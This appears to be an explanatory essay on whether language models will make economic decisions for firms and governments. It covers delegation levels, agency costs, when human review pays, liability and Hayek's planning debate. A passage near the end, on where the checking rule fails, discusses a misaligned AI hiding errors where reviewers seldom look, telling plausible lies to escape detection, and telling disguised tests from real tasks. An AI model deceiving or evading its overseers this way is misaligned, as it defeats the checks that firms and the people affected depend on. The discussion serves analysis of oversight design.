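# Will language models make economic decisions in place of people, and who stays responsible?

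## How ChatGPT raised the question, and the terms needed to answer it

A language model is a computer program that produces text, including plans, code and instructions to other software. Since the end of 2022, people have asked these programs what to charge, whom to hire and which supplier to use, and some now let the program place the order. Will language models take over economic decisions from people in firms and governments, and who is responsible when one of those decisions goes badly?

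An economic decision is any choice that commits money, goods, labour or public funds. Machines made some of these choices long before 2022. Banks used software to score loan applicants, funds used it to trade shares, and supermarkets used it to reorder stock. But each system did one job, using data that someone had already arranged in rows and columns. A credit-scoring program cannot help a manager decide whether to open a second shop. The economist Anton Korinek drew the same contrast in *Language Models and Cognitive Automation for Economic Research* (2023). He wrote that the AI systems of the 2010s were powerful in specific applications such as recognising images, while the new models had an increasingly broad range.

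OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it gained more than 100 million users in two months. Users could give it any problem they could put into words. Our manager could now describe the second shop, paste in the rent and last year's takings, and receive a reply that read like an adviser's memo.

### Language models and agents

Developers train a language model on terabytes of books, articles and web pages, hiding some of the words and adjusting the model until it guesses them better. To guess well, the model has to learn grammar and a good deal about what words refer to. In Korinek's example, it has to learn that someone who loves cats and dogs is fond of animals, but that when it rains cats and dogs the subject is the weather. A second round of training turns the model into an assistant. According to OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT (2022), human trainers wrote sample conversations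 and ranked alternative answers by quality, and the company used the rankings to steer the model towards the answers people preferred. That stage had no source of truth to check an answer against, and OpenAI warned that the model sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect" replies. Korinek explained that this is dangerous because an authoritative style in human writing usually goes with knowledge, but the models had learned the style without becoming reliable on the substance.

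On its own such a model only writes. The one Korinek tested in early 2023 could not reach the internet, kept nothing from one session to the next and handled about 3,000 words at a time. An agent is a language model with tools, such as an email account, a payment card or a company's stock database. The model writes a line in an agreed format, say a request for the current stock of plywood. Ordinary software around the model reads the line, looks up the figure and adds it to the text in front of the model, which then writes its next line, perhaps a message to a supplier. The loop runs until the task is finished or something stops it. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, a test of AI assistants on everyday errands, call the surrounding software the harness. It matters a great deal for economic decisions, because it settles what the model can spend. Take away the payment tool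 and the same model is back to giving advice. (Economists use "agent" for any party who acts for another, as a manager acts for shareholders, which is a different idea.)

### The older rule, and the question after ChatGPT

An older position held that machines should not make decisions at all. Its best-known statement is on a page supposedly from a 1979 IBM training course: "A computer can never be held accountable, therefore a computer must never make a ..."

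The only evidence for this wording seems to be one image, so it would be rash to treat it as IBM's policy of the time. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) collects what is known about its origin. Someone found the page among their father's work papers, and a Twitter user posted it in February 2017 and later wrote that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the collection several times without finding it, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. IBM still quotes the text on its website, where *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025) opens with it and labels it "IBM Training Manual, 1979". *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) instead describes it as a slide from a presentation.

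The old rule is that a computer must not make decisions because it cannot answer for them. This follows only if whoever makes a decision must also answer for it, and firms do not work like that. A purchasing clerk picks the supplier, and the director answers to the owners for the clerk's choice. A defender of the rule can reply that the director can question and dismiss the clerk, and that the clerk is careful partly for that reason. A model has no job to lose, and much of the later dispute is about how much that difference matters.

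After ChatGPT was released, the question of whether language models will make economic decisions in place of people returned as a practical one. *Can ChatGPT become your next chief strategy officer?*, from the Milan business school SDA Bocconi, considers the question for firms and answers no. It argues that strategy deals with ill-defined problems, where finding the right question is a large part of the work, and that ChatGPT only answered the questions people put to it. It also argues that a program that returns the most typical answer will leave a firm at about the average, while strategy is meant to help it do better. This second objection could still hold if the models improve greatly, because rivals that consult the same model may all get the same advice.

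Korinek's paper of February 2023 raised the question for governments indirectly. Korinek thought that in the long term AI systems might produce "superior economic models by themselves". The paper was about research, but treasuries and central banks rely on economic models to set budgets and interest rates, so an institution that used models produced by AI would be handing over part of those decisions. Korinek also wrote that ultimate responsibility for a language model's output "always rests with the human user".

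### Decisions of firms and decisions of states

Enterprise decisions include prices, purchases, hiring and strategy. National ones include budgets, public procurement (what the state buys, and from whom), interest rates and economic planning. They differ in size, in who bears the losses and in who is owed an explanation. A firm that sets its prices badly loses customers to a rival, and most of the damage stays with its owners, staff and creditors. A country has one budget and one central bank rate, its citizens cannot quickly switch to another country, and most of those who bear a loss had no part in the decision. Firms must explain their decisions to owners and lenders, and states must explain theirs to parliament, auditors, courts and voters.

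Planning poses a separate difficulty because, as Friedrich Hayek argued, the knowledge it needs is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. Procurement is the national decision closest to ordinary business, since an order for office paper looks much the same in a ministry as in a company. Albania has given a virtual minister a role in procurement.

### Five levels of delegation

Delegating means giving another party the authority to decide on one's behalf, and a firm can delegate to varying degrees. Suppose a furniture maker is running low on birch plywood.

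| Level | What the model does | What the buyer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model informs | Reports that 60 sheets remain, that the workshop uses 20 a day, and what three suppliers charge | Chooses the supplier and the quantity and writes the order |
| 2. The model recommends | Proposes 400 sheets from the second supplier, with reasons | Takes the proposal or chooses differently, then writes the order |
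| 3. The model decides subject to approval | Settles supplier, quantity and price and fills in the order | Releases the order or refuses it |
| 4. The model decides under supervision | Sends the order itself | Follows a log, and can cancel an order or halt the model |
| 5. The model decides alone | Sends this order and all later ones | Nothing; the firm finds the orders in its accounts |

A simple way to tell the levels apart is to consider what happens when the buyer goes on holiday. At the first three levels, no plywood arrives and the workshop stops after three days, while at the fourth and fifth, plywood arrives whether or not anyone wanted it. The step from approval to supervision is therefore the largest on the scale, because from supervision onward an order goes out unless somebody stops it.

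Scales of this kind are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea machines from a distance, through the levels of driving automation, to the five-level scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). That scale names each level after the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Its levels are divided slightly differently from those in the plywood case. The agent contacts an "approver" only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, which mixes the third and fourth levels of the plywood case. An "observer" can read the logs and pull an emergency switch but has no other control.

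Feng and colleagues' main claim also applies to economic decisions. The designer chooses an agent's level of autonomy, and it does not rise by itself as models improve. They show this by describing how the same model with the same tools would handle one request, for a report on the economic effects of generative AI, at all five levels. A firm can therefore keep a very capable model at level one. They also separate how far an agent acts without its user from how much its tools allow it to do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may run unsupervised all day without harming anyone. Similarly, a model that reorders printer paper on its own, up to 50 euros a month, is at level five with almost nothing at stake, while one that recommends a merger is at level two even though the whole company is at stake. Anyone who reports that a firm "lets AI decide" therefore has to give both the model's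 level and the limit on what it can do.

The third level is also less secure than it looks. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping", in which bored users approve whatever comes up. They add that an agent that can earn money only after a simple approval carries much the same risk as one that needs no approval. The fifth level is still unusual. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several such scales, most agents are not fully autonomous.

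### Coordinating and controlling

Larger tasks involve several agents, and two roles hold most of the authority. A coordinating agent divides the work, assigns the parts to other agents or to people, sets the order of the steps and combines the results. A controlling agent checks others' proposals against a budget, a rule or a target, and approves them, sends them back or stops them. In the furniture firm, the coordinator would ask one agent for a sales forecast and another for suppliers' quotes before drafting the order. The controller would hold the order back because it exceeds the monthly limit.

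Models can also fill these two roles, which people often expect to keep for themselves while models do the rest. Feng and colleagues count an AI system that calls on another one as that system's user, and they warn that a group made up entirely of fully autonomous agents may be difficult to steer, debug and audit. Koc and colleagues in effect used a model as a controller when they had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol grade most of the work that the tested models handed in. To check its grading, they had people grade a sample of the same requirements without seeing its verdicts. The model had passed 12 of the 76 requirements that the people marked as failed, or roughly one in six. A firm considering using a model to check its purchases would want to know what share of faults the model lets through in the firm's own orders.

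### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the model orders 4,000 sheets of plywood when the workshop needed 400, the buyer releases the order without reading it, and the supplier refuses to take back the surplus. Who is responsible?

Responsibility can mean causing an outcome, and in that sense the model's output and the buyer's click are together responsible. This kind of responsibility doesn't require a mind, since a storm can be responsible for a damaged roof. Someone deserves blame only if they knew or should have known better and could have acted otherwise. That points to the buyer, unless the manager had given the buyer 300 orders to release that morning. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. The purchasing manager may owe the director an explanation even without having seen the order. Liability is the legal duty to pay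 compensation or bear a penalty. The furniture maker is the deployer, the party that puts the model to use, and it will probably have to pay for the plywood regardless of who made the mistake. It may then try to recover the money from the developer that made the model.

Writers on AI often shift from one sense to another. The IBM page is about accountability. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Will ChatGPT Shape Business, Society and Employment?* reports on a panel at the business school where the decision scientist Theodoros Evgeniou asked whether doctors or lawyers who put an AI's decision above their own judgement are culpable, and whether their insurance would cover the mistake. The first question is about blame and the second about liability. Korinek's remark that responsibility rests with the user could be meant in any of the last three senses, and it is more plausible in some than in others.

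Bonderud's article shows why the confusion matters. In April 2024 a Tesla in "full self-driving" mode killed a motorcyclist, and its driver admitted to looking at a phone at the time. The police arrested the driver, but Bonderud sees a case for holding Tesla, the safety regulator and the programmers responsible too, and quotes the consultant Guy Pearce: "shared accountability often leads to no accountability". That is a fair worry about explanations, since each party can point to the next. It is also fair about blame, since there may be nobody who meets the conditions for it, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. It is less convincing about compensation, because a court can order several parties to contribute to the same loss.

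### What models can do in late 2026

The models have changed a great deal since the one Korinek tried. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives them tasks and rates the difficulty of each by how long people took to do it. In METR's original results, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

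Models do worse on tasks that have no automatic check. METR also had them design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reported. Some economic decisions are easy to check. A company can compare a reorder quantity with next month's sales, for example. Strategy is harder to judge because it can take years to fail and nobody sees what the alternative would have earned. SDA Bocconi's doubts about judgement have therefore held up better than its description of the technology.

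The tasks in ShellBench are closer to everyday purchasing. Koc and colleagues built 100 of them from patterns in more than 10 million real requests to personal assistants, and most come with a folder of messy files, some outdated or contradictory. An attempt passes only if it meets every requirement. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average pass rate, 62.5%, and passed all three attempts on just under half of the tasks. Across all 19 models, 17.1% of attempts broke at least one safety requirement. In a task with a freight payment, 340 of 846 attempts failed the payment requirement, though Koc and colleagues stress that such counts record failures against a grading sheet and do not mean that money left an account.

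The grading is strict. In one task, the models had to choose a restaurant from conflicting records. They chose the right one in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed. Most of the others failed only because the models did not name the files that supported their choice, as the request had asked. That omission would matter little to someone looking for a place to eat, but someone who must later justify a purchase to an auditor would need to know which files supported it.

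Consumers are already adopting AI agents without waiting for better scores. Meta reported in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up its assistant Muse within six weeks, and that shopping was the most common use. OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, can browse, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that the company extended them on 2 December from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 one. On the selling side, Anthropic's model Claude has run small shops.

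Most of this buying still needs a person's consent. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, for example, an agent notices a price cut on a television the user has just bought and starts a refund request "once you approve". The payment system in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) requires a security check for every purchase. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026), the user reviews the items, total and card and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan, and the system records what the user allowed. This is the third level of delegation, and the record can serve as evidence in a later dispute. OpenAI expects that users will eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on amount, category or period, which would be the fourth level. Sellers may not cooperate. United Airlines has announced that it will block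 agents from booking tickets, and Amazon already stops them from buying on its platform.

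## The theory of when a firm should let a model decide

The economic theory of delegation predates language models and starts from the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as the owner of the furniture firm, has no time to make every decision and hands some to another party, such as a buyer. The buyer knows more about plywood than the owner and wants slightly different things, perhaps an easy week or lunch with a favourite supplier. In 1976 Jensen and Meckling called the resulting losses agency costs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises these as the principal's spending on monitoring, the other party's spending on commitments that restrict its own choices, and the loss from decisions that still differ from the ones the principal would have made.

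Delegating to a model still has agency costs, even though *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) considers that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda. Nobody can write down an objective completely, so an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. An agent also acts on information that the principal never sees and might have rejected, such as a supplier's web page. In the plywood case, an instruction to get the lowest price per sheet could alone have produced the order for 4,000 sheets, if the discount was best at that quantity. Firms often use pay and promotion to align a human buyer's aims with their own. The remedies left for a model, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, are human review of its actions and built-in constraints such as a spending limit.

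### Formal and real authority

Human review may give a firm less control than it expects. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior and a subordinate both investigate a set of possible projects. If the superior learns what the projects are worth, they pick the best one for the firm. Otherwise, they approve whatever the subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly would probably be worse.

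Let E be the chance that the superior learns how the projects compare, and e the chance that the subordinate does. The firm's best project earns B, and the subordinate's favourite earns a fraction α of that. Before subtracting the cost of investigating, the firm can expect to earn E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B. If the superior investigates one proposal in ten and the subordinate always knows how the projects compare, the subordinate's choice goes through nine times in ten, even though the superior signs every time. A superior who approves every proposal without investigating has an E of zero and keeps only formal authority.

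Such a manager is not necessarily lazy, because in the economic model approving is the best thing an uninformed superior can do. Superiors are more often uninformed when they have too many subordinates or too little time, and language models could easily create both conditions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the supply of machine work grows with computing power while the supply of human checking does not. The third level of delegation, approval, can therefore turn into the fifth without anyone changing the rules. Real authority can move even at the second level, where the language model only recommends. For example, if it shows a buyer three suppliers out of thirty, it has already rejected the other twenty-seven. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even while managers keep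 the final signature.

Aghion and Tirole gave two reasons for handing over formal authority as well. A subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more reason to look for good projects, and people will accept lower pay for a job with more freedom. Neither reason applies easily to a model, because the firm sets its computing time and pays it no wage. The main remaining gain is saving the manager's time. Under what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the subordinate acts without prior approval, but the superior can stop the project later, at a cost, if the loss looks large. This saves much of the manager's time while keeping some control, and it is close to the fourth level, supervision.

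### Prediction and judgement

Another strand of theory concerns which part of a decision a machine can do. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) separates prediction, which means using known information to generate new information, from judgement, which means working out how much each outcome is worth. Its example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. Suppose software estimates a 5% chance of fraud on a purchase of 200 euros, so that approving it costs the bank 10 euros on average. The same prediction can justify either choice, depending on what the bank loses by turning away an honest customer. If it loses 8 euros, refusing costs 7.60 on average, so the bank should refuse. If it loses 20 euros, refusing costs 19 on average, so the bank should approve.

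In this theory, prediction and judgement are complements as long as judgement is not too difficult, so people's judgement becomes more valuable as the price of prediction falls. But Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only humans can exercise judgement, because an AI had no way to work out people's preferences. That was reasonable for fraud software, but a language model can estimate how much offending a customer costs the bank, give its reasons, and revise the figure when the bank explains that it is trying to win back young customers.

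Part of judgement now consists of predicting the firm's own preferences, so the split between prediction and judgement no longer marks what machines can't do. This works when past decisions reveal settled preferences. It works less well for a choice between closing a plant and cutting everyone's pay, because the owners may have no settled view until they argue about it. Even a model that can weigh jobs against profits has only the authority the firm gives it.

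### Why a firm might accept a less reliable AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) takes Aghion and Tirole's model and replaces the superior's own investigation with an AI. The AI finds the firm's best option with some probability, at no extra cost. A person finds out what the options are worth with a probability that depends on effort. If the AI has the final say, the person's work matters only when the AI finds nothing, so the person tries less hard as the AI improves. The paper calls this falling "asleep at the wheel". A person with the final say has more reason to investigate, though having a good AI to fall back on weakens that reason too.

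In the paper's simplest version, with the AI in charge, the AI finds the best option with probability E, and the person's chance of finding an answer is 1 − E. The firm then earns E + (1 − E)² × α of the best possible profit, where α is the value of the person's favourite option as a share of the best one. If α is 90%, the firm earns 90% with no AI. An AI that finds the best option half the time halves the person's chance of finding anything, and the firm earns 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9, or 72.5%. The AI has to succeed about 89% of the time before the firm does better than it did with no AI.

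A firm might therefore hold back the quality of its AI. A nearly perfect AI should replace the person, while a weak one should assist and leave the decision to the person. The firm benefits from improving a weak AI as long as the person's effort hardly changes in response. If effort responds strongly, Athey and colleagues find that the firm may prefer a worse AI than is technically possible, or even one biased towards options the person dislikes, so that the person works harder to avoid its recommendations.

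The numbers depend heavily on how well the person does without AI. The simplest version assumes that the person always finds an answer alone. If the person found one only half the time, the firm would earn 45% without AI and about 61% with the mediocre AI. The model also leaves out what happens after the choice. *The Allocation of Decision Authority Revisited* (Itoh and Morita, 2025) adds a stage in which the person must carry out the chosen project, again with more or less effort.

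### When a check pays

Suppose now that the firm has given the model a job and must decide whether a person should review each result. Let p be the chance that a result contains an error, q the chance that a reviewer catches an error that is there, L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of one review. Without a review, the firm loses p × L on average. With one, it pays c and still loses L whenever the reviewer misses an error, which comes to c + p × (1 − q) × L. The second sum is smaller than the first when

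p × q × L > c.

This assumes that fixing an error found in time costs nothing. Factories have long had a similar rule. Michel Baudin's blog (2017) gives the version that the quality expert W. Edwards Deming published in 1986, which divides the cost of inspecting one piece (c) by the cost of accepting a defective one (L). The factory should inspect every piece if the share of defectives is above that ratio, and none if it is below. If inspectors catch only a share q of the defectives, the threshold rises from c/L to c/(q × L).

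Suppose the furniture maker has grown into a supplier of fitted kitchens, and a model turns customers' measurements into 1,000 production orders a month. A wrong order costs 5,000 euros to fix. A reviewer costs 40 euros an order and catches 60% of errors, so review saves money only if the model gets more than 1.33% of orders wrong.

| Error rate | Share of the loss the firm bears | Value of a check to the firm | Orders checked | Errors reaching customers | Monthly cost to the firm | Monthly cost to customers |
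|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | All | 60 euros | 1,000 | 8 | 80,000 euros | 0 |
| 1% | All | 30 euros | 0 | 10 | 50,000 euros | 0 |
| 2% | Half | 30 euros | 0 | 20 | 50,000 euros | 50,000 euros |

The first two rows show that a better model can let more errors reach customers. At an error rate of 2%, the model makes 20 errors and reviewers catch 12, so 8 reach customers. At 1%, it makes only 10, but checking is no longer worth its price, so all 10 reach customers. The firm is still better off, because its total cost falls by 30,000 euros. Customers receive fewer faulty kitchens than before only if the error rate drops below 0.8%.

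The increase happens because the firm can only review an order fully or not at all. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo 2026), the reviewer can choose how many minutes to spend, and each further minute finds fewer of the remaining faults. The best plan is to keep reading until the chance of a missed fault falls to a level that doesn't depend on how good the model is. If a fault takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to deal with if missed, that level is about 0.85%. Drafts from a model that errs 10% of the time and from one that errs 2% of the time are then equally likely to contain a fault after review, and the better model only saves time. The kitchen firm's result therefore holds for all-or-nothing reviews but is weaker where a reviewer can skim.

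Lijo also tested how an AI reviewer makes this choice. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 could look up any of the nine figures in a short company brief. Its instructions set a cost for each lookup and each missed error, which made a full check worthwhile above an error rate of 4.5%. In 96% of the reviews where it had the true error rate, it looked up either nothing or all nine figures, and it switched from nothing to all nine at a rate between 2% and 5%. The test covered only one model, which was given the costs explicitly, so it is weak evidence about people, but a firm might set up a controlling agent this way.

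### Finding out the error rate

The rule needs a value for p, which a firm can easily get wrong. In the first row of the table, customers see an error rate of 0.8% because reviewers have removed the other errors. A manager who mistakes this for the model's own error rate will conclude that it is below the tipping point and cancel the reviews, and 20 faulty kitchens will go out the next month. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) argues that a firm should authorise an agent based on the success rate of its uncorrected work, because the corrected rate also depends on how diligent the reviewers are. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats the amount of authority as the quantity to optimise, and would base trust mainly on outside validation rather than the model's stated confidence.

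By Lijo's formula, the kitchen firm would need roughly 225 orders in a row without an error before it could be 95% confident that the model's error rate was below the tipping point. Ordinary reviews miss four errors in ten, so they could not establish that those orders were error-free.

Overconfidence lets errors through. Lijo told the AI reviewer that the error rate was 3%, but it was really 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. No briefs went out with a wrong figure when the reviewer had the true rate. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

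### The economic case for liability

In the last row of the table, the sales contract makes customers pay half the cost of a kitchen that doesn't fit, so an error costs the firm 2,500 euros. Even at an error rate of 2%, a check is then worth only 30 euros to the firm, less than the check costs, so the firm stops checking. This lowers the firm's monthly costs from 60,000 to 50,000 euros but raises its customers' costs from 20,000 to 50,000. The firm will start checking again only if it bears at least two-thirds of the loss.

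The economic argument for liability is that the party that chooses whether to check a model's decisions will do the right amount of checking if it also pays for the errors. Aghion and Tirole cite a related argument from the law and economics scholar Steven Shavell that a superior should also be responsible when it has the power to intervene and the subordinate could not pay for the damage. This argument fits models well because they have no money. Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, also hold that people who give an AI agent the right to decide implicitly accept accountability for what it does.

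The deployer should not necessarily pay for everything. The kitchen firm controls the checking, but the developer has far more influence on the error rate, and customers may measure their walls less carefully if somebody else always pays. In *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) study how to share liability between the developer and the deployer. In their model, the developer chooses the accuracy and price of an AI whose predictions may lead the deployer to harm outsiders.

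### The reviewer's own interest

Inside the firm, the employee who does the checking bears even less of the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI unchecked, or hand it over and check the result. In its example, success rather than failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, and the worker succeeds 75% of the time. Suppose the worker can't spot the AI's errors, and doing the task takes effort equivalent to 2. If the AI succeeds 60% of the time, delegating lowers the worker's expected payoff from success by 2.1 and saves 2 in effort, so the worker does the task by hand. If the AI improves to 65%, the loss is only 1.4, so the worker delegates. The better AI therefore lowers the quality of the work, even though the worker chose correctly given their own payoffs. The institution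 loses 2.6 in expected success and counts the worker's saved effort at only 30% of its value, or 0.6, so it ends up 2 worse off than if the worker had done the task by hand.

The worker also switches from delegating nothing to delegating everything at a single threshold, which may be why oversight in a firm can look sound until shortly before it fails. Huang and colleagues find that AI has the opposite effect on workers who are good at checking, making them more valuable to the institution.

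Paying reviewers to be careful becomes more expensive as the model improves. Suppose careful review of an order costs the reviewer 10 euros' worth of effort, and the firm pays a bonus for every order that turns out right. The effort raises the chance of the bonus by the error rate times the catch rate (p × q). With the same catch rate of 60%, the bonus must exceed 833 euros per order at an error rate of 2%, and 16,667 euros at 0.1%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves in general that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of motivating people to make the effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. The paper builds on research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists three ways a rational firm may respond: delay the AI, rely on it entirely and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable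 one that keeps people alert. The last resembles Athey and colleagues' conclusion.

The result depends on paying for accuracy. A firm that can observe checking can reward it directly, and Huang and colleagues find that such rewards make workers check more of what they delegate. A firm could also plant known errors among the orders and pay workers for each one they find, so that finding an error would no longer be rare.

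Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, expect many firms to give up on careful work. They assume that AI saves more effort on passable work than on careful work. Suppose careful work took an employee 100 units of effort and passable work took 60, and AI lowers these to 90 and 20. If passable work succeeds three times in four, the lowest wage that makes care worthwhile for the employee rises from 160 to 280. A firm may then redesign the job around passable work, even where careful work would create more total value.

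### Where the rule fails

The checking rule uses an average loss, which can hide a rare but disastrous error. If 999 errors in 1,000 cost 500 euros and the other one costs 4.5 million, L is still about 5,000 euros. The expensive error would bankrupt a firm with assets of one million euros, and the firm would pay less than a quarter of the cost. Even full liability will therefore not make such a firm check enough. Applying the rule to each order separately partly solves this problem. At an error rate of 1%, the kitchen firm should review any order where a mistake would cost more than 6,667 euros and leave the rest unchecked.

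Errors may also cluster. A rate of 2% can mean 20 wrong orders every month, or 49 perfect months followed by one in which a software update ruins all 1,000. The average cost is the same, but in the second case the firm must cover 5 million euros at once. The formula understates the value of checks in that case, because finding one error exposes the others. A reviewer who looked at ten orders a month, for 400 euros, would almost certainly notice the bad batch. If a second model does the checking, it may make the same mistakes as the first. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that measured oversight can then look stable while real errors increase.

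The catch rate also varies. People tire, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. Suppose the kitchen firm's error rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, and its reviewers' catch rate drops from 60% to 40% as a result. If the firm still checks everything, the number of errors reaching customers rises from eight a month to nine. Higher volume can also let more errors through. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the applications to a review agency and better screening halves its error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by 50%.

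The most serious problem is a model whose aims differ from the firm's. The rule treats errors as random accidents, but such a model could place them where reviewers seldom look, and the catch rate for those errors would be close to zero. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) objects that economic models like Aghion and Tirole's assume the principal knows how far the other party's aims diverge, which is unrealistic for AI. In *Friend or Foe* (2025), the designer doesn't know whether an AI wants to help or to harm, and a hostile AI tells only lies plausible enough to escape detection. Earlier work it discusses proposes mixing disguised tests with real tasks, so that a hostile AI either gives itself away or has to behave well throughout. This works only if the AI cannot tell the tests from the real tasks, and 225 clean audits prove little about a model that can. *Friend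 or Foe* instead looks for ways to bound the possible damage by limiting the AI's information and discretion. A firm does this crudely when it caps an agent's spending at 50 euros a month, which limits the loss whatever the agent's aims.

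## Theoretical arguments on whether a model could steer a whole economy

The kitchen firm could work out when a review was worth paying for because it knew what a review and a wrong order would each cost. Both costs depend on prices set in markets for timber, transport and labour, where thousands of other people buy and sell. A model running a whole economy would have no such outside prices to use, and economists have argued since 1920 about whether anyone can plan an economy without them.

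### From Mises to Lange's computer

Ludwig von Mises started the debate in 1920 by arguing that planners could not calculate rationally, however able they were. If the state owns all the factories, mines and machines, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Suppose engineers can build a railway through a hill, which needs a lot of labour, or around it, which needs a lot of steel. Without prices, they cannot tell which route takes less away from other things people want.

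Oskar Lange answered in 1936 that a planning board could set prices. Households would still choose their jobs and what to buy, and the managers of state factories would pick the cheapest production method at the board's prices. The board would raise the price of steel if it ran short and lower it if it piled up. This trial and error would lead to much the same prices as a competitive market.

Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that a planner could not gather all the necessary knowledge in one place, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) explain in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. Much of this knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as a machine standing idle or a ship about to sail half empty. The people on the spot often cannot put what they know into words, and a report may be out of date by the time it reaches the planner.

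In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that a computer could now solve the planners' equations in less than a second, which made the market look like a pre-electronic calculating device. Lange still saw a use for markets, because computers had limited capacity, but thought computers were especially useful for planning long-term investment, where current prices are a poor guide. Faster computing does not resolve Hayek's objection, because somebody still has to supply the numbers. Language models reopen the question because they can work from emails, manuals and conversations, which might contain much of the missing knowledge.

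### The tin example

Hayek illustrated the role of prices with tin. When a mine closes or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal, the price rises. The higher price gives a canning factory enough reason to use a thinner coating or switch to glass, even if it doesn't know why the price rose. Demand for glass then rises, and the adjustment spreads to substitutes for tin and to substitutes for those, although hardly anyone involved knows how it started.

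Suppose that a model with access to every firm's records took over the job of the price.

| What the decision depends on | What the records would show | What they would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| How much tin there is | Stocks, shipments and mine output | Errors, and tin that firms keep off the books |
| Why it is scarce | The closure of the mine, perhaps within minutes | Very little |
| Who could use less | Recipes, and how each firm reacted to past price rises | What a firm would do in a shortage unlike any before |
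| What could replace it | Known alternatives and their costs | Whether a new coating works on a given machine, which nobody knows before trying it |
| Which new uses deserve tin | Projects that firms have written down | Ideas that people have not written down or not yet had |
| How much customers care | Sales at past prices | What customers would give up for canned food now |
| Whose use should give way | Contracts and laws | The answer, because this is a choice and not a fact |

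In the second row, the model does better than the price. The day after a tin mine closes, tin may cost the same whether the mine will reopen in a week or never. A factory owner who knows which can decide whether to rebuild the production line. The later rows are harder for the model because several of the gaps concern things nobody knows yet, which people usually discover by trying something at their own expense.

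### Whether ChatGPT changes the argument

The economist Pierre Lemieux, writing on the blog EconLog, thinks that ChatGPT does not make central planning any more feasible. A planner ultimately needs to know how much millions of people value one thing against another. People reveal this through buying and selling, so without free markets much of the information would not exist for a machine to read. Lemieux also doubts that machines will ever understand what they write. He describes a test in which ChatGPT was asked whether a person who is twice as old as another today will be 100 when the younger turns 50. ChatGPT said yes, accepted an algebraic proof that this was wrong, and then repeated the mistake with other numbers.

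Current models solve such puzzles easily, so the test is now weak evidence. It also had little bearing on planning, since software can reorder a supermarket's stock without understanding anything. The argument about valuations holds up better because it doesn't depend on how capable the model is. But it only shows that a planner cannot abolish markets and keep the information they produce. A planner who left the markets open and saw every transaction could know a great deal.

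Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI favours central decision-making. They call the local knowledge Hayek described "inalienable", meaning that its holder could not transfer it to anyone else. AI makes more of it transferable. Scanning software digitises archives, models learn experienced workers' methods from transcripts, and other systems find patterns in card fraud that no person could list. Hayek's examples included half-empty journeys and surplus stock, and a retailer like Walmart now has data on both. AI also lets a head office process more information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits per second, while a model can take in hundreds of pages at once.

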